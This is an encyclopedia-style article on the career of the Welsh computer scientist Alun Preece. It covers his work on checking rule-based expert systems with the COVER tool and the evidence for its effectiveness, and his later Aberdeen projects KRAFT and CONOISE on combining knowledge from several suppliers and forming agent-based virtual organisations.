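# Alun Preece: from knowledge-based systems to security research at Cardiff

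## Preece's career and the field he entered

Alun Preece is a Welsh computer scientist who has worked on expert systems, on software that combines information from many sources, and on defence and security research. The staff list in Cardiff University's *People* gives his posts as Professor of Intelligent Systems and Co-Director of the Security, Crime and Intelligence Innovation Institute. His career spans two periods of artificial intelligence (AI). The earliest paper listed in *Alun Preece's Publications* is a 1988 conference paper on expert systems for primary health care, from a time when much of applied AI consisted of programs that reasoned with rules written by people. The entries for 2017 include a survey he co-wrote on how far people can interpret deep learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data instead of following written rules. Cardiff University's *Browse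 by Current Cardiff authors* lists a later paper, written with five co-authors in 2024, on interactions that involve explanations.

### Degrees and posts

According to *Alun Preece's Bio*, Preece was born in Cardiff and spent his first 24 years in Wales. He took a BSc and a PhD in computer science at Swansea, then spent five postdoctoral years abroad, at Concordia University in Montréal and the University of Savoie in Chambéry. He returned to the UK in 1994 and spent 13 years in computing science at the University of Aberdeen. In December 2007 he moved back to Cardiff as Professor of Intelligent Systems.

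In 1989, about the time he left for Canada, Preece won a best technical paper award at the Expert Systems 89 conference for work on checking rule-based expert systems. He continued this work at Concordia with funding from the telephone company Bell Canada, and developed COVER, a program that searches expert systems for faults. He kept working on the subject at Savoie and in his first years at Aberdeen. His later papers increasingly deal with combining knowledge from separate databases and organisations, in projects such as KRAFT and CONOISE. By 2015 he described his work on checking AI software as "in the more distant past". According to *Alun Preece's Recent Professional Activities*, he also served for ten years, from 1999, on the committee of the British Computer Society's specialist group on AI, and chaired a 2001 conference on knowledge-based systems and applied AI.

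His two biographies describe his first role at Cardiff differently. He arrived as leader of the Informatics group according to the one he last updated in 2015, and as Director of Research in the School of Computer Science and Informatics according to Cardiff University's later profile, *Professor Alun Preece*. He may well have held both posts, but each biography mentions only one.

The dates of his defence work are also unclear. According to the later profile, he served as UK Academic Technical Area Lead in the first International Technology Alliance (ITA), a research programme funded by the US and UK governments and led by IBM. The profile lists the years 2006 to 2016 beside the alliance's name, but he was still at Aberdeen in 2006, so these may be the programme's dates and not exactly his own. He was clearly involved early, though. His publication list has three papers from the alliance's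 first annual conference in 2007 and a magazine article about the alliance from the same year, and he did not move to Cardiff until that December.

### What a knowledge-based system is

Preece first worked on programs known as "expert systems" or "knowledge-based systems". *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) treats the two terms as synonyms. "Knowledge-based system" gradually became the more common term, partly because much of the knowledge in these programs never came from an expert.

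A knowledge-based system solves problems by reasoning over an explicit store of knowledge about its domain, often in the form of if-then rules. The store of rules and facts is the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts of a particular case. Preece and colleagues use a small example about universities, which in plain English contains these three rules:

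1. If someone is a professor, that person has a PhD.
2. If someone has a PhD, that person has a BSc.
3. If someone has a BSc, that person is a graduate.

The first rule, in logical notation, is PROFESSOR(x) → HAS_DEGREE(x, PhD), where x can stand for anyone. The condition comes before the arrow and the conclusion after it. When the condition holds, the rule "fires", meaning the engine adds the conclusion to its stored facts.

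Suppose a user enters one fact, that Marvin is a professor. Only rule 1 has a condition that matches, so the engine substitutes Marvin for x, fires the rule, and adds a second fact, that Marvin has a PhD. That fact satisfies rule 2, which yields a BSc, and the BSc satisfies rule 3, which establishes that Marvin is a graduate. An engine can also work backwards. To determine whether Marvin is a graduate, it finds the rule that would establish this, then the rule that would establish that rule's condition, and so on until it reaches a condition that requires an answer from the user.

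The engine contains nothing about universities, so a developer could replace these rules with rules about faulty pumps and keep the same engine. Companies sold products based on this principle. The best-known example is EMYCIN, short for "Empty MYCIN", which developers made by removing the medical knowledge from an early expert system called MYCIN.

*The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1996 review by O'Keefe and Preece, sets three minimum conditions for calling a program a knowledge-based system. The developer must be able to identify some text or objects as the knowledge, which rules out mixing it with the procedures that control the program. Some of the knowledge and reasoning must be qualitative. At least some of the inference must also depend on knowledge that changes as the program runs, as when Marvin's PhD made rule 2 applicable. A program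 can meet these conditions even if it is written in an ordinary language such as C, and using a rule-based language does not guarantee that it will. O'Keefe and Preece also excluded artificial neural networks, the technology behind deep learning. They saw these as closer to statistical methods such as regression, though they thought a network could usefully sort raw data before a knowledge-based system reasoned about it.

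By then the field had seen a decade of mixed commercial results. O'Keefe and Preece found that the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. In loan approval, for instance, a system could settle the routine applications and pass the rest to an expert, which worked well when routine cases made up perhaps 80% or more of the volume. Other systems worked out which parts a customer's order required, gave advice on machine repair, or criticised a user's design. Knowledge-based systems meant to help executives think through a decision had largely failed. The software controlled the order of the questions, and users who wanted to manage the problem their own way looked for ways around it.

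### Why these systems were hard to test

Knowledge-based systems suited problems that nobody could reduce to a fixed procedure. In his 1998 workshop paper *Building the Right System Right*, Preece calls these problems ill-defined. Such a system uses its knowledge to search for a solution, often with no guarantee that it will find one or that the one it finds will be the best, though for many purposes a good attempt is enough.

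The difficulties begin with specifying what the system should do. Preece's example is a program that plans how to load vehicles. It is easy to state that the program must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the people operating the vehicle. A quality requirement might be that at least 90% of the loading plans come within 15% of the optimum, but the optimum may be very hard to determine, and then nobody can check whether the program meets the requirement. Preece reasoned that if the problem is ill-defined, the users' requirements will be too. The developer could easily also be relying on experts who were unable to explain what they knew.

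The most common way to test a knowledge-based system was to run it on cases that experts had already solved and compare the answers. O'Keefe and Preece thought this convenient but saw several weaknesses. The old cases have to resemble the ones the system will be used on. Solutions that experts once admired may be out of date, as happens in medicine. Experts also contradict one another, which makes it unclear whose answer the program should match. No set of test cases is guaranteed to expose every fault in a complex program, though that is true of software in general.

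In principle, mathematical proof could avoid the limits of testing. A developer writes a precise specification, then proves that the program conforms to it. But the proof is only as good as the specification, and O'Keefe and Preece doubted that anyone could write a complete one for many medical, legal or business systems. Businesses liked the technology partly because they could start without one and let the requirements change as the work went on. Developers also tended to cut testing unless lives, money or a critical operation depended on the result, because most testing methods applied late in a project, when money was short and managers wanted the system in use.

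*Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of North American work up to the early 1990s, traces the problem of validation back to the pioneering systems. Before 1982 developers mostly ran test cases on a prototype and judged the output. They soon had to ask what standard an expert system should meet, and how many cases of what kind are enough. Both questions were still open when Preece wrote. The line of work he joined was automatic checking. Most people in the field regard the first automatic checker as the one that a group at Stanford University built in 1982 for a system called ONCOCIN. It looked for rules that were redundant, in conflict or missing, without using any knowledge of the system's subject.

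### Verification and validation

All of this literature uses the terms verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated specification, while validation means checking that it meets its users' actual needs. Preece's 1998 paper borrows a formula from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as "building the system right" and validation as "building the right system".

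The three rules about Marvin show how a program can pass verification and still give false answers. Suppose the specification says the program should classify every professor as a graduate. The program does so without contradiction, so it passes. Now suppose a university wants to use it to find out which of its staff hold degrees. Some professors have no PhD, and a few may have no degree at all. The program would wrongly classify those with no degree as graduates because rule 1 is false, even though its reasoning is valid. Checking the program against its specification would not reveal the error, so someone has to compare its answers with the facts about real people.

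Preece treats verification as a necessary part of validation, since a badly built system is unlikely to be the one users need, but not as the whole of it, because a specification rarely captures everything they want. That seems right, and the gap between the specification and what users want is widest for the ill-defined problems on which these systems were most useful. Tools like COVER are limited for the same reason, since they examine only the knowledge base and cannot show whether the system meets users' needs.

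Preece's own usage varied somewhat. In the 1992 paper with Shinghal and Batarekh, verification has the narrower sense of checking a rule base for anomalies, which are logical irregularities that suggest an error without proving one. In the later North American survey, Preece makes validation the general term and divides it by the kind of result a test gives. Verification tests have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a knowledge base is consistent. Evaluation tests need judgement, for example about whether a certain percentage of correct cases is good enough. The practical point is much the same in all three versions, that a computer can do a good deal of the first kind of checking by itself, while people have to do most of the second.

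### From single systems to agents

In the mid-1990s Preece's work widened from single knowledge-based systems to groups of them. In *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using COVERAGE*, a 1997 paper from Aberdeen, Lamb and Preece give two reasons for having several systems cooperate. The problem may cover a large area, as in a telecommunications network, with each system responsible for one region, or the systems may have different specialities, like the members of a human team.

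Developers commonly built such a group by turning each system into an agent, a program that acts with some independence and exchanges messages with other programs. Lamb and Preece adopted a design in which an agent has two layers. The lower layer solves problems in the domain and can be an ordinary knowledge-based system. The upper layer handles cooperation, and keeps one record of the tasks its own agent can do and another of what each acquaintance can do, what information it needs and what it will return.

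In one of their examples, an agent has values for the place and the date but needs one for the weather. Its records list another agent as able to produce a forecast from those two items, so a rule in its upper layer sends that agent a request. Lamb and Preece call it a "breach of contract" if the records are wrong and the second agent's rules cannot produce the forecast. They noted that the reliability of such groups had received little attention, even though a group of agents is considerably more complex than any one system in it.

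## Finding faults in rule bases: the COVER tool and its tests

COVER, the program Preece developed at Concordia, examines a knowledge base without running it. Lamb and Preece explain that the developer first translates the system's rules into COVER's own modelling language. They also list the facts a user may enter, the conclusions the system should be able to reach, and the combinations of facts that cannot occur together, such as a person who is both male and pregnant. COVER then searches for anomalies using no other knowledge of the subject.

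### Four kinds of anomaly

In their 1992 survey, Preece and colleagues used formal logic to define the anomalies, because earlier definitions were often so loose that it was hard to tell what a given tool detected.

A rule is redundant if removing it would leave the system's final conclusions the same for every permissible input. The three rules about Marvin already lead from "professor" to "graduate" through his degrees, so a fourth rule, "if someone is a professor, that person is a graduate", would be redundant. In a simpler case, one rule makes every tenured professor a member of the faculty and another makes every professor a member. The rule about tenure adds nothing, and logicians say the more general rule "subsumes" it. Rules that can never fire are also redundant, as are rules whose conclusion is neither a final conclusion nor used by another rule, perhaps because someone typed PROFESOR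 for PROFESSOR.

Ambivalence, which Preece later called conflict, means that a permissible input can lead to conclusions that cannot all be true. Suppose one rule classifies anyone enrolled in a graduate course as a graduate student, another classifies anyone enrolled in an undergraduate course as an undergraduate, and the developer has declared that nobody can be both. If Marvin takes one course of each kind, the system concludes that he is both. The developer then has to decide whether the fault is in the rules, the input or the restriction.

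Circularity occurs when a chain of rules leads back to its starting point. For example, the rules "if someone has a degree, they are a graduate" and "if someone is a graduate, they have a degree" form a loop. An engine can guard against looping forever, but at least one of the rules is useless unless the user can enter both facts directly.

A knowledge base is deficient if some permissible input leads to no conclusion. For example, a university's system might let users record someone as a visiting lecturer but contain no rule about visiting lecturers.

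None of these is necessarily an error, and the cause may differ from the symptom. The general rule about professors might subsume the rule about tenure only because its author forgot a condition excluding honorary professors. COVER would report redundancy, but the remedy would be to add the missing condition, not delete a rule.

### Three checks and what they cost

In 1994 Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, grouped the anomalies by how much computation it takes to find them. Integrity checks need the least. COVER keeps tables of the permitted inputs, the intended conclusions and everything the rules can conclude. It goes through the rules once, looking up each condition and conclusion, so the work is proportional to the number of rules, n. This exposes conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses, and inputs that no rule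 mentions.

Rule checks compare every rule with every other to find subsumed rules and conflicting pairs. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 151,000 for 550 rules, so the work grows with the square of n. In practice COVER needed less work, because it had to compare the conditions of two rules closely only when their conclusions matched or contradicted each other.

Some anomalies, such as the redundant fourth rule about professors, appear only across chains of rules, so comparing rules in pairs will not find them. To find these, COVER runs an extension check, which works out every chain of rules that could fire. If rules have b conditions on average (the breadth) and chains have d rules on average (the depth), there are about b^d paths to trace. With b = 3, that is 81 paths when d = 4 and 59,049 when d = 10.

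The chains that Preece and Shinghal met in practice were short, which limited this growth even in large systems. They tried COVER on five systems, whose dimensions are given in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet. The average depth was between 1 and 2 in all five, and the breadth between 2 and 6. For DMS1, the largest, the formula gives 5² = 25. The formula is only a rough guide to running time, since the extension check still took hours on DMS1. The number of rules evidently did not determine the running time either, because the check took only seconds on DISPLAN, which had 350 rules and a breadth of 2, but minutes on three systems with fewer rules.

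Preece and Shinghal suspected that most systems had short chains, and that research into much faster algorithms would therefore help only a few. They admitted that their evidence was partly anecdotal. GIBUS, a satellite battery monitor that Preece later studied in France, had a breadth of 6 and chains of up to 14 rules, for which the formula gives 78 billion paths. That figure overstates the problem because it is based on the longest chain rather than the average, but GIBUS was still deeper than the first five systems.

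Missing rules are also difficult to find, because COVER has to generate combinations of inputs and test whether any rule covers them. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, so COVER tries only combinations of items that appear together in existing rules or chains, and lets the user limit the search further. As a result, it can overlook a missing rule about items that no existing rule or chain connects.

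### What COVER found in real systems

The developers of the five systems considered them finished and had delivered them to users after testing them by other means, usually on many real and invented cases. The counts below come from Preece's 1998 review, which covers four of the five systems. Size is the number of rules plus the number of declarations, such as permitted inputs.

| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
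|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | Choosing adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | Health care planning | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | Fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

More than half of the 118 anomalies were in DISPLAN. Preece and Shinghal thought this was because it was the only rule base that extensively used rules with variables, which give a designer more chances to make mistakes.

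The review leaves out NEURON, a system for neurological diagnosis. It describes the other four as independently developed real applications, and NEURON may be missing because it came from Concordia. The description does not fit the other four perfectly either. MMU FDIR was a demonstration system, never used operationally. For DISPLAN, the 1994 paper names the client, the UK Health Service, but not the builders. Preece was publishing on expert systems for health care by 1988, so he may have had some part in it. The 1994 paper also lists missing rules for DMS1, where the review has a blank. The one example that Preece and Shinghal describe was harmless, so the blank may mean that none of DMS1's missing rules was a real error.

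The clearest error was in the NASA program, which diagnosed faults in a jet-powered backpack for astronauts. One rule was supposed to report a failure when the backpack's automatic attitude hold (AAH), which uses gyroscopes to keep the astronaut steady, did not correct a roll. Its conditions included "aah off" and "gyro on". Preece and Shinghal had specified that these could not occur together, so COVER reported that the rule could never fire. The first condition should have been "aah on".

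DISPLAN had an error of a kind that arises during maintenance. Under an original rule, a lucid patient has no problem with mental state. The developers later introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without revising the whole knowledge base to match. Under one newer rule, assessing a lucid patient's mental state is irrelevant, and under a more general one, there is no problem in any irrelevant category. Together these two rules made the original one redundant. In another part of DISPLAN, two rules produced different answers, "no" and "irrelevant", to whether a homeless patient was going home.

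Many anomalies did correspond to errors, but Preece and Shinghal found three common exceptions:

- Some subsumed rules did no harm because the engine always tried the more specific rule first. In DMS1 one rule required four warning lamps and another required three of the same four, with different advice on which circuit cards to replace. The order of the rules ensured that the right one fired. Preece and Shinghal disliked hiding knowledge in the order of rules, but the alternative was more complicated rules, and nobody changed the system.
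- Some designers had written loops on purpose, to represent reasoning that really was circular.
- Some "missing" rules were for cases in which the system should do nothing. COVER asked what DMS1 should conclude if a fuse had not blown and the user had replaced it, but nobody would replace a fuse that had not blown.

The integrity checks performed best because they took little computation and the anomalies they found were very likely to be errors. The study does not show how many errors COVER missed, because nobody knew the total.

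### Rushby's criticism

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, had argued in the late 1980s that the theory behind anomaly detection was poorly understood. The makers of the early tools spoke of consistency and completeness without properly defining either. The definition of consistency in ordinary logic is too weak for rule bases. Under that definition, "if p then q" and "if p then not q" are consistent, since both are true whenever p is false, but a user who enters p into an expert system with both rules gets both q and its opposite. Rushby also thought that if such crude tools found faults, many deeper ones probably remained.

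Preece and Shinghal rejected the criticism about theory. They accepted that the early literature was unclear, but thought it was straightforward to restate precisely what the tools did. Their own definition of ambivalence covers the example, because it counts a rule base as ambivalent if any permissible input leads to a forbidden combination of conclusions. If p is a permissible input, the two rules conflict.

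The worry about deeper faults is harder to dismiss, and the NASA program is evidence for it. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, had already examined that program by hand and with simple tools, and had found the "aah off" mistake in four of its rules. Worse, they found that the program worked only because of the order in which its developers had happened to enter the rules, even though the manual for the rule language warned that this order guaranteed nothing. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, the program flagged a control unit as possibly faulty, then reported it as sound without testing it.

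COVER could not have found this fault, because Preece and Shinghal defined anomalies by what the rules mean as statements and assumed that the inference engine worked properly. They regarded this as a strength, since developers could then check the engine separately. That is reasonable for a system whose rules are independent statements of knowledge, but Rushby and Crow considered the NASA program an ordinary step-by-step procedure written as rules, and reproduced what it did in 100 lines of BASIC.

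### Five evaluations

Preece looked for every study that had measured how well these methods worked, and found five. *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (2001) covers the same five as his 1998 review, so apparently no new studies had appeared in between.

The study least favourable to automatic checking came from the University of Minnesota. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in the specification, design and finished program of a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. A simple anomaly checker found 38% of the specification faults, 27% of the design faults and 19% of the faults in the finished program. Test cases chosen to exercise the parts of the program found 54%, 68% and 74%, and test cases chosen from its required functions found 75%, 92% and 62%. Preece objected that a system this small could be tested on every possible input, which is rarely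 possible in industry, and that the checker could compare only pairs of rules. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that a better checker would have found more faults than testing did.

Two of the other studies, Rushby and Crow's and the COVER study by Preece and Shinghal, used the NASA program. Preece gave Rushby and Crow's work little weight as a comparison of methods because they had found real faults instead of planting known ones, and so had no control. The COVER study lacked a control for the same reason, and it did not compare COVER with other methods.

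The best evidence for COVER's approach came from the US company SAIC, where Miller, Hayes and Mirsky planted faults in two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and groups of nuclear experts looked for the faults. Some read the rules unaided, some used VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, and some used a simulation of a more advanced tool called MetaCheck. The groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. Those using VERITE found 59% of the planted faults, and those using MetaCheck found 69%. The comparison was useful because reading the rules was the most common way of checking business systems, but Preece thought that method was arguably the least reliable. The study did not compare using the tools with running test cases.

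Preece, Talbot and Vignollet made that comparison at Savoie, using GIBUS, the battery monitor. GIBUS had 207 rules and had already been validated, so they treated it as correct. Colleagues experienced in building such systems independently planted 77 faults in three copies, without regard to what the tools could detect. The team then ran three tools on each copy: SACCO, which looks for conflict and redundancy; a simple completeness checker; and SYCOJET, which generates test cases.

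Together the tools revealed 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%. SACCO found 30, the completeness checker 26 and testing 25. They found all 13 faults in references to objects but only one of the ten wrong numbers, which neither checker was designed to detect. Only the completeness checker detected deleted rules, finding five of the six. The tools differed far more in the time they took than in the number of faults they found. For each copy, SACCO took 16 minutes of computer time and two hours of human analysis, and the completeness checker took one second and four hours. Testing took two days of computing to generate the cases, which covered at most 46% of the rules, and two days of analysis.

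These figures do not include experts' time. Experts would normally have to supply the right answers and pick out the harmless anomalies, but here the correct copy of GIBUS was enough for both tasks.

Preece and colleagues concluded that the tools complemented one another and that developers should use all three types. The advice is sound, but the later reviews overstate the evidence for it. They say that under 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, while the original results give 24 out of 55, or 44%. The completeness checker alone found 13 of the other 31 faults, testing alone found ten and SACCO alone found eight.

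Preece concluded that the evidence was sparse. The studies used different systems, different tools and slightly different kinds of fault, so their results were almost impossible to combine. Nobody had measured the value of formal proof. He proposed a much larger study, in which researchers would build sample systems of every type, plant faults modelled on real ones, and try every method on each system. He expected this to be very difficult, partly because developers did not like to advertise their failures. He added that the evidence for ordinary software engineering was hardly any better.

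### What a specification adds

Anomaly checkers cannot detect rules that are consistent but false, such as the rule that every professor has a PhD, and better evidence would not have changed that. Meseguer and Preece compared a consistency check to checking that a numerical program never produces a number too large for the computer to store, in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications* (1995). Such a check is useful, but it does not show that the program's calculations are correct.

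To get further, a checker needs requirements specific to the subject. Their examples are that a diagnostic system must never ignore a possible cause that could kill the patient, however unlikely, and must never prescribe a dangerous dose. If developers write such requirements in a formal language, a program can check the system against them. Meseguer and Preece distinguished a "black box" specification, which states only what output should follow from what input, from a "glass box" specification, which also describes how the system should reach that output. Developers could check the two against each other before building anything and catch errors while they were still easy to fix.

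Because complete specifications were hard to write, Meseguer and Preece suggested that developers of complicated systems might specify only certain aspects, in separate "mini-models". They knew of no practical experience with using such specifications to check knowledge-based systems, so their paper makes a case for trying the idea but gives no evidence that it works.

### Extending the checks to groups of agents

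By 1997 Lamb and Preece had extended COVER to groups of cooperating agents, in a tool called COVERAGE. Each agent has a lower layer for problem-solving and an upper layer for cooperation. COVERAGE runs COVER unchanged on the rules in each lower layer, then looks for anomalies within the upper layer, mismatches between an agent's two layers, and mismatches between one agent's records and another's.

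The layers may use different names for the same thing. In the weather example, the upper layer's "location" and "date" correspond to "home" and "today" in the lower layer, and if they were matched incorrectly, the agent could not produce the forecast it had offered. A subtler fault occurs when the names match but no chain of rules leads from the stated inputs to the stated result. Checking for this fault takes the most computation because it uses COVER's list of every inference chain, and Lamb and Preece again relied on the chains being short. Checking agents against one another is simpler. COVERAGE reports a disagreement if one agent's records attribute a task to another agent that does not list it among its own abilities.

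COVERAGE had the same limitation as COVER, but it mattered more in a system of several agents. COVERAGE checked each agent's knowledge, but not what happened when the agents exchanged messages and revised their plans. Lamb and Preece thought there were too many possible interactions to check in advance, and suggested making the checker an agent itself so that it could monitor the others as they worked. They had not yet tried COVERAGE on a real system.

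## Aberdeen: combining knowledge and services from many sources

Preece only gradually moved away from checking AI software, something he later wrote that he "used to worry about". COVERAGE, his checker for groups of agents, dates from the same years as KRAFT, a project that began in 1996 to combine knowledge held by different organisations. His talk slides, *Distributed Knowledge Technologies for Intelligent Web Services*, outline DISCOVER, a tool that combined these two interests. It checked whether a knowledge base was consistent with a common ontology, a shared, formal vocabulary that defines the concepts of a domain and their relations, so that several knowledge bases could work together.

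### KRAFT and the small print

KRAFT stands for Knowledge Reuse And Fusion/Transformation. The universities of Aberdeen, Cardiff and Liverpool ran the project with the telecommunications company BT. BT and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it. *KRAFT*, the 1997 paper that set out the plan, had 22 authors. The first was Peter Gray of Aberdeen, and those from Cardiff included Alex Gray and Nick Fiddian, who worked with Preece for most of the decade before he moved to Cardiff.

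The KRAFT project dealt with products assembled from several suppliers' parts. A database search can find parts for sale, but the conditions for using them are often in a footnote to the catalogue. KRAFT represented these conditions as constraints that any acceptable solution must satisfy.

Earlier American projects had tried to let programs exchange almost any kind of knowledge, but their language was so complicated that few people adopted it. Exchanging only data was simpler but left out the conditions that applied to the data. Constraints were a compromise between these approaches. A constraint states what must be true without giving a procedure for achieving it, so the team expected constraints to be easier to translate and combine than program code from different databases.

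Preece, Hui and colleagues (2001), in *KRAFT*, the main account of the finished system, use the example of an invented company, Storage Inc, whose Zip disk drives work only with a PC that has a USB port. The company's own database expresses this in its own terms, which a program elsewhere would not recognise, so KRAFT translates the rule into the shared ontology:

| Part of the rule | Storage Inc's database | Shared ontology |
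|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Not stated | The drive's vendor is "Storage Inc" |
| Product | Belongs to the class `zip_drives` | Belongs to the class `disk_drive` and has the type "Zip" |
| Computer | `connected_pc` | `host_pc` |
| Port | "USB" is in the PC's list of port types | At least one of the PC's ports, each a separate object, has the type "USB" |

A database that lists only one company's products can omit the vendor's name, but a shared network must include it. The closest shared term for `zip_drives` is `disk_drive`, which is broader. If the translator only swapped the terms, the rule would require a USB port for every disk drive from every company. KRAFT therefore attached a condition to this pair of terms, so that the translator also adds the vendor and the type whenever it makes the swap.

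### From the user to the solver and back

KRAFT had three kinds of agent. Wrappers connected outside systems, such as databases or user interfaces, to the network and translated in both directions. Facilitators kept a directory of the services each agent advertised. Mediators processed the knowledge they collected, for example to work out which parts fit together.

Preece and colleagues illustrate the process with a customer who wants a PC with a Pentium III processor but not Windows 98:

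1. The customer enters these requirements, and the wrapper for the user's program translates them into constraints in the shared ontology.
2. The wrapper asks the facilitator which agent can configure PCs. The facilitator replies with a mediator's advertisement, and the wrapper sends the request to that mediator.
3. The mediator uses the facilitator to find vendors, whose wrappers send their small print in translated form. One rule is that Windows NT needs at least 32 megabytes of memory. The mediator adds general rules of design, for instance that the operating system must fit on the hard disk.
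4. The mediator combines all the constraints into a single problem. It turns some of them into database queries, so that vendors send only parts that have a chance of being suitable.
5. The mediator sends the candidate parts and the remaining constraints to a constraint solver, an existing program with its own wrapper. The solver eliminates values that break a constraint and searches what is left for combinations that satisfy them all.
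6. The solutions return through the mediator to the user's wrapper, which translates them for display.

The mediator does not need a list of vendors in advance. A new vendor can join by writing a wrapper, which takes some work, and advertising its products to the facilitator.

### The BT demonstration

BT specified a realistic test in which one of its network designers had to connect a customer's site to BT's network by choosing a nearby access point and a suitable router. The team built simplified versions of BT's list of access points and of the 3Com and Cisco catalogues, and added rules from BT's designers. They created the two catalogues independently so that the wrappers would have to handle real differences between them.

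In *A knowledge processing system for data service network design*, Fiddian, Marti and colleagues (1999) trace a request of each kind. In the first, the user asked for an access point that offered a particular data service within a certain distance of a map position. The system chose Ipswich, which was easy because the position was exactly that of the Ipswich access point.

The second request better illustrates why KRAFT combined constraints. The customer needed a bandwidth of 123 units, and a designer's rule required a router's bandwidth to be at least what the customer needs. The mediator needed both constraints to deduce that it could ignore any router below 123 units, and it put that condition into its query to the vendors. The solver applied the other constraints and returned two routers.

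The agents ran at all four partners' sites, and the matchmaking, translation and combination of constraints all worked. Performance was "sluggish", which Preece and colleagues attributed largely to the use of Prolog and Java. They gave no response times and did not compare the system's choices with those of BT's designers, so the test showed that the design was feasible but not that it was better than existing practice. They also acknowledged that the prototype was too small to show whether KRAFT could work at the scale of the internet. Preece, Hui and colleagues (2001) took up that problem in *Designing for scalability in a knowledge fusion system*, but Preece's talk slides, which cite work from 2001, list scalability tests as future work.

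According to his publication list, Preece and six co-authors won a best technical paper award in 1999 for a paper on KRAFT, ten years after his award for work on checking expert systems.

### Forming a temporary partnership

KRAFT could not make suppliers keep their promises. Its designers had assumed that all the partners were cooperative and trustworthy, which Preece called "clearly a naive assumption" in *A Mediator-Based Infrastructure for Virtual Organisations* in 2001. He proposed a new kind of mediator to supervise deals. Agents could browse freely, but binding sales had to go through this mediator. It would record broken commitments in a database of reputations and could ban the worst offenders.

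The next project, CONOISE (Constraint-Oriented Negotiation in an Open Information Services Environment), focused on forming partnerships. BT funded it, and the researchers came from Aberdeen, Southampton and Cardiff. In *Agent-based formation of virtual organisations*, Norman, Preece and colleagues (2004) describe how independent companies could form a "virtual organisation", a temporary partnership that supplies a service as if it were one company. In their example, a customer wants films, news, text messages and phone calls on a mobile device, and no single provider offers all four. An agent acting for the customer finds possible providers in a directory, invites bids and chooses a combination.

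Each provider's agent first has to decide whether it can make an offer. It can bid alone, bid together with existing partners, look for new partners or decline. Suppose that agent *i* can supply an amount *Rᵢ* of some resource, starting at time *Sᵢ* and lasting for *Dᵢ*. Let *δᵢ(t)* be 1 while the agent is available, which means when *Sᵢ* < *t* ≤ *Sᵢ* + *Dᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. The partners can supply an amount *r* throughout a period if, at every time *t* in it,

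*R₁δ₁(t) + R₂δ₂(t) + … + Rₙδₙ(t) ≥ r*

The resources of the agents available at any moment must add up to at least *r*. Norman and colleagues give an example with three agents that can supply 10, 20 and 30 units of bandwidth. A customer wants 40 units from time 0 to time 80. The 30-unit agent is available throughout, the 20-unit agent until time 50, and the 10-unit agent from then on. Together they can supply 50 units until time 50 and 40 units from then until time 80, so they can accept the job.

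If the first agent had already promised its 10 units to someone else, the partners would be 10 units short after time 50. The program would identify the shortfall, and the agent could either invite other companies to fill it or consider breaking the earlier promise. Shao, Gray and colleagues explain in *Supporting Formation and Operation of Virtual Organisations in a Grid Environment* that the program marks each existing commitment as true or false, according to whether the agent could keep it and still take on the new one.

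### Why the bids needed a special auction

The customer's agent then has to choose among the bids. Holding a separate auction for each service can cause problems because a provider's price for one service may depend on what else the customer buys. In one of Norman and colleagues' examples, a provider charges 30 per film and 3 per news update for small orders, but 20 and 2 if the customer takes at least ten films and 24 updates. With 24 updates, nine films would cost 342 in total and ten would cost 248. Another provider sells text messages and phone calls only as a pair, and in separate auctions it might win one without the other.

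CONOISE therefore used a combinatorial auction, in which each bid can cover any bundle of items, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. One of the team's methods always finds the cheapest combination, but its worst-case running time is proportional to *mn(K + 1)^(mn)* for *m* items, *n* bidders and at most *K* price bands per item. With four items, four bidders and three price bands, the formula gives about 69 billion. With eight bidders, it gives about 6 × 10²⁰.

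A second method is faster, taking time proportional to *n*², but may miss the best combination. Norman and colleagues concluded that CONOISE could guarantee a set of partners that was optimal or very close to it. That conclusion seems too strong for the second method, because the limit they give on its error grows with the number of bidders and items.

CONOISE considered customers' ratings of each service as well as its price. It also recorded what those customers had expected, so that it could give more relevant advice. In an invented example, one news provider scores 0.85 out of 1 among customers with modest expectations and 0.20 among demanding ones, while its rival scores 0.60 and 0.50. A simple average would favour the first provider for everyone, although a demanding customer would probably prefer the second. However, the 0.20 comes from a single customer, and dividing ratings by expectations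 will often leave very few in each group.

### Keeping the partnership working

CONOISE-G, the follow-up, dealt with what happens after a partnership forms. The UK government and BT funded it. *Monitoring, Policing and Trust for Grid-Based Virtual Organisations*, by Patel, Teacy and colleagues, has 15 authors from the same three universities and BT. Its example is a visitor to the 2012 Olympics who buys a package of video, news and ticket services. One provider promises smooth video and then lets the quality drop, and another advertises tickets it does not have.

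The project added three safeguards:

- **Monitoring.** An agent compares the quality of each service with the contract. If the news service falls below the agreed level, it alerts the partnership's manager, which invites new bids and replaces the provider.
- **Policing.** When a member complains, a policing agent obtains the contract, gathers evidence from both sides and decides whether anyone has broken it. It acts only on complaints because investigating every transaction would take too much work in a large network.
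- **Trust.** Each agent estimates the probability that a provider will do what it has promised, using its own experience where it has enough. Otherwise it asks other agents, and gives less weight to those whose past opinions proved inaccurate.

Many earlier methods of judging reputations discounted opinions that differed from the majority's, which assumes that most agents are honest. TRAVOS, the CONOISE-G method, works without that assumption but needs a record of each adviser's earlier opinions and of what happened afterwards.

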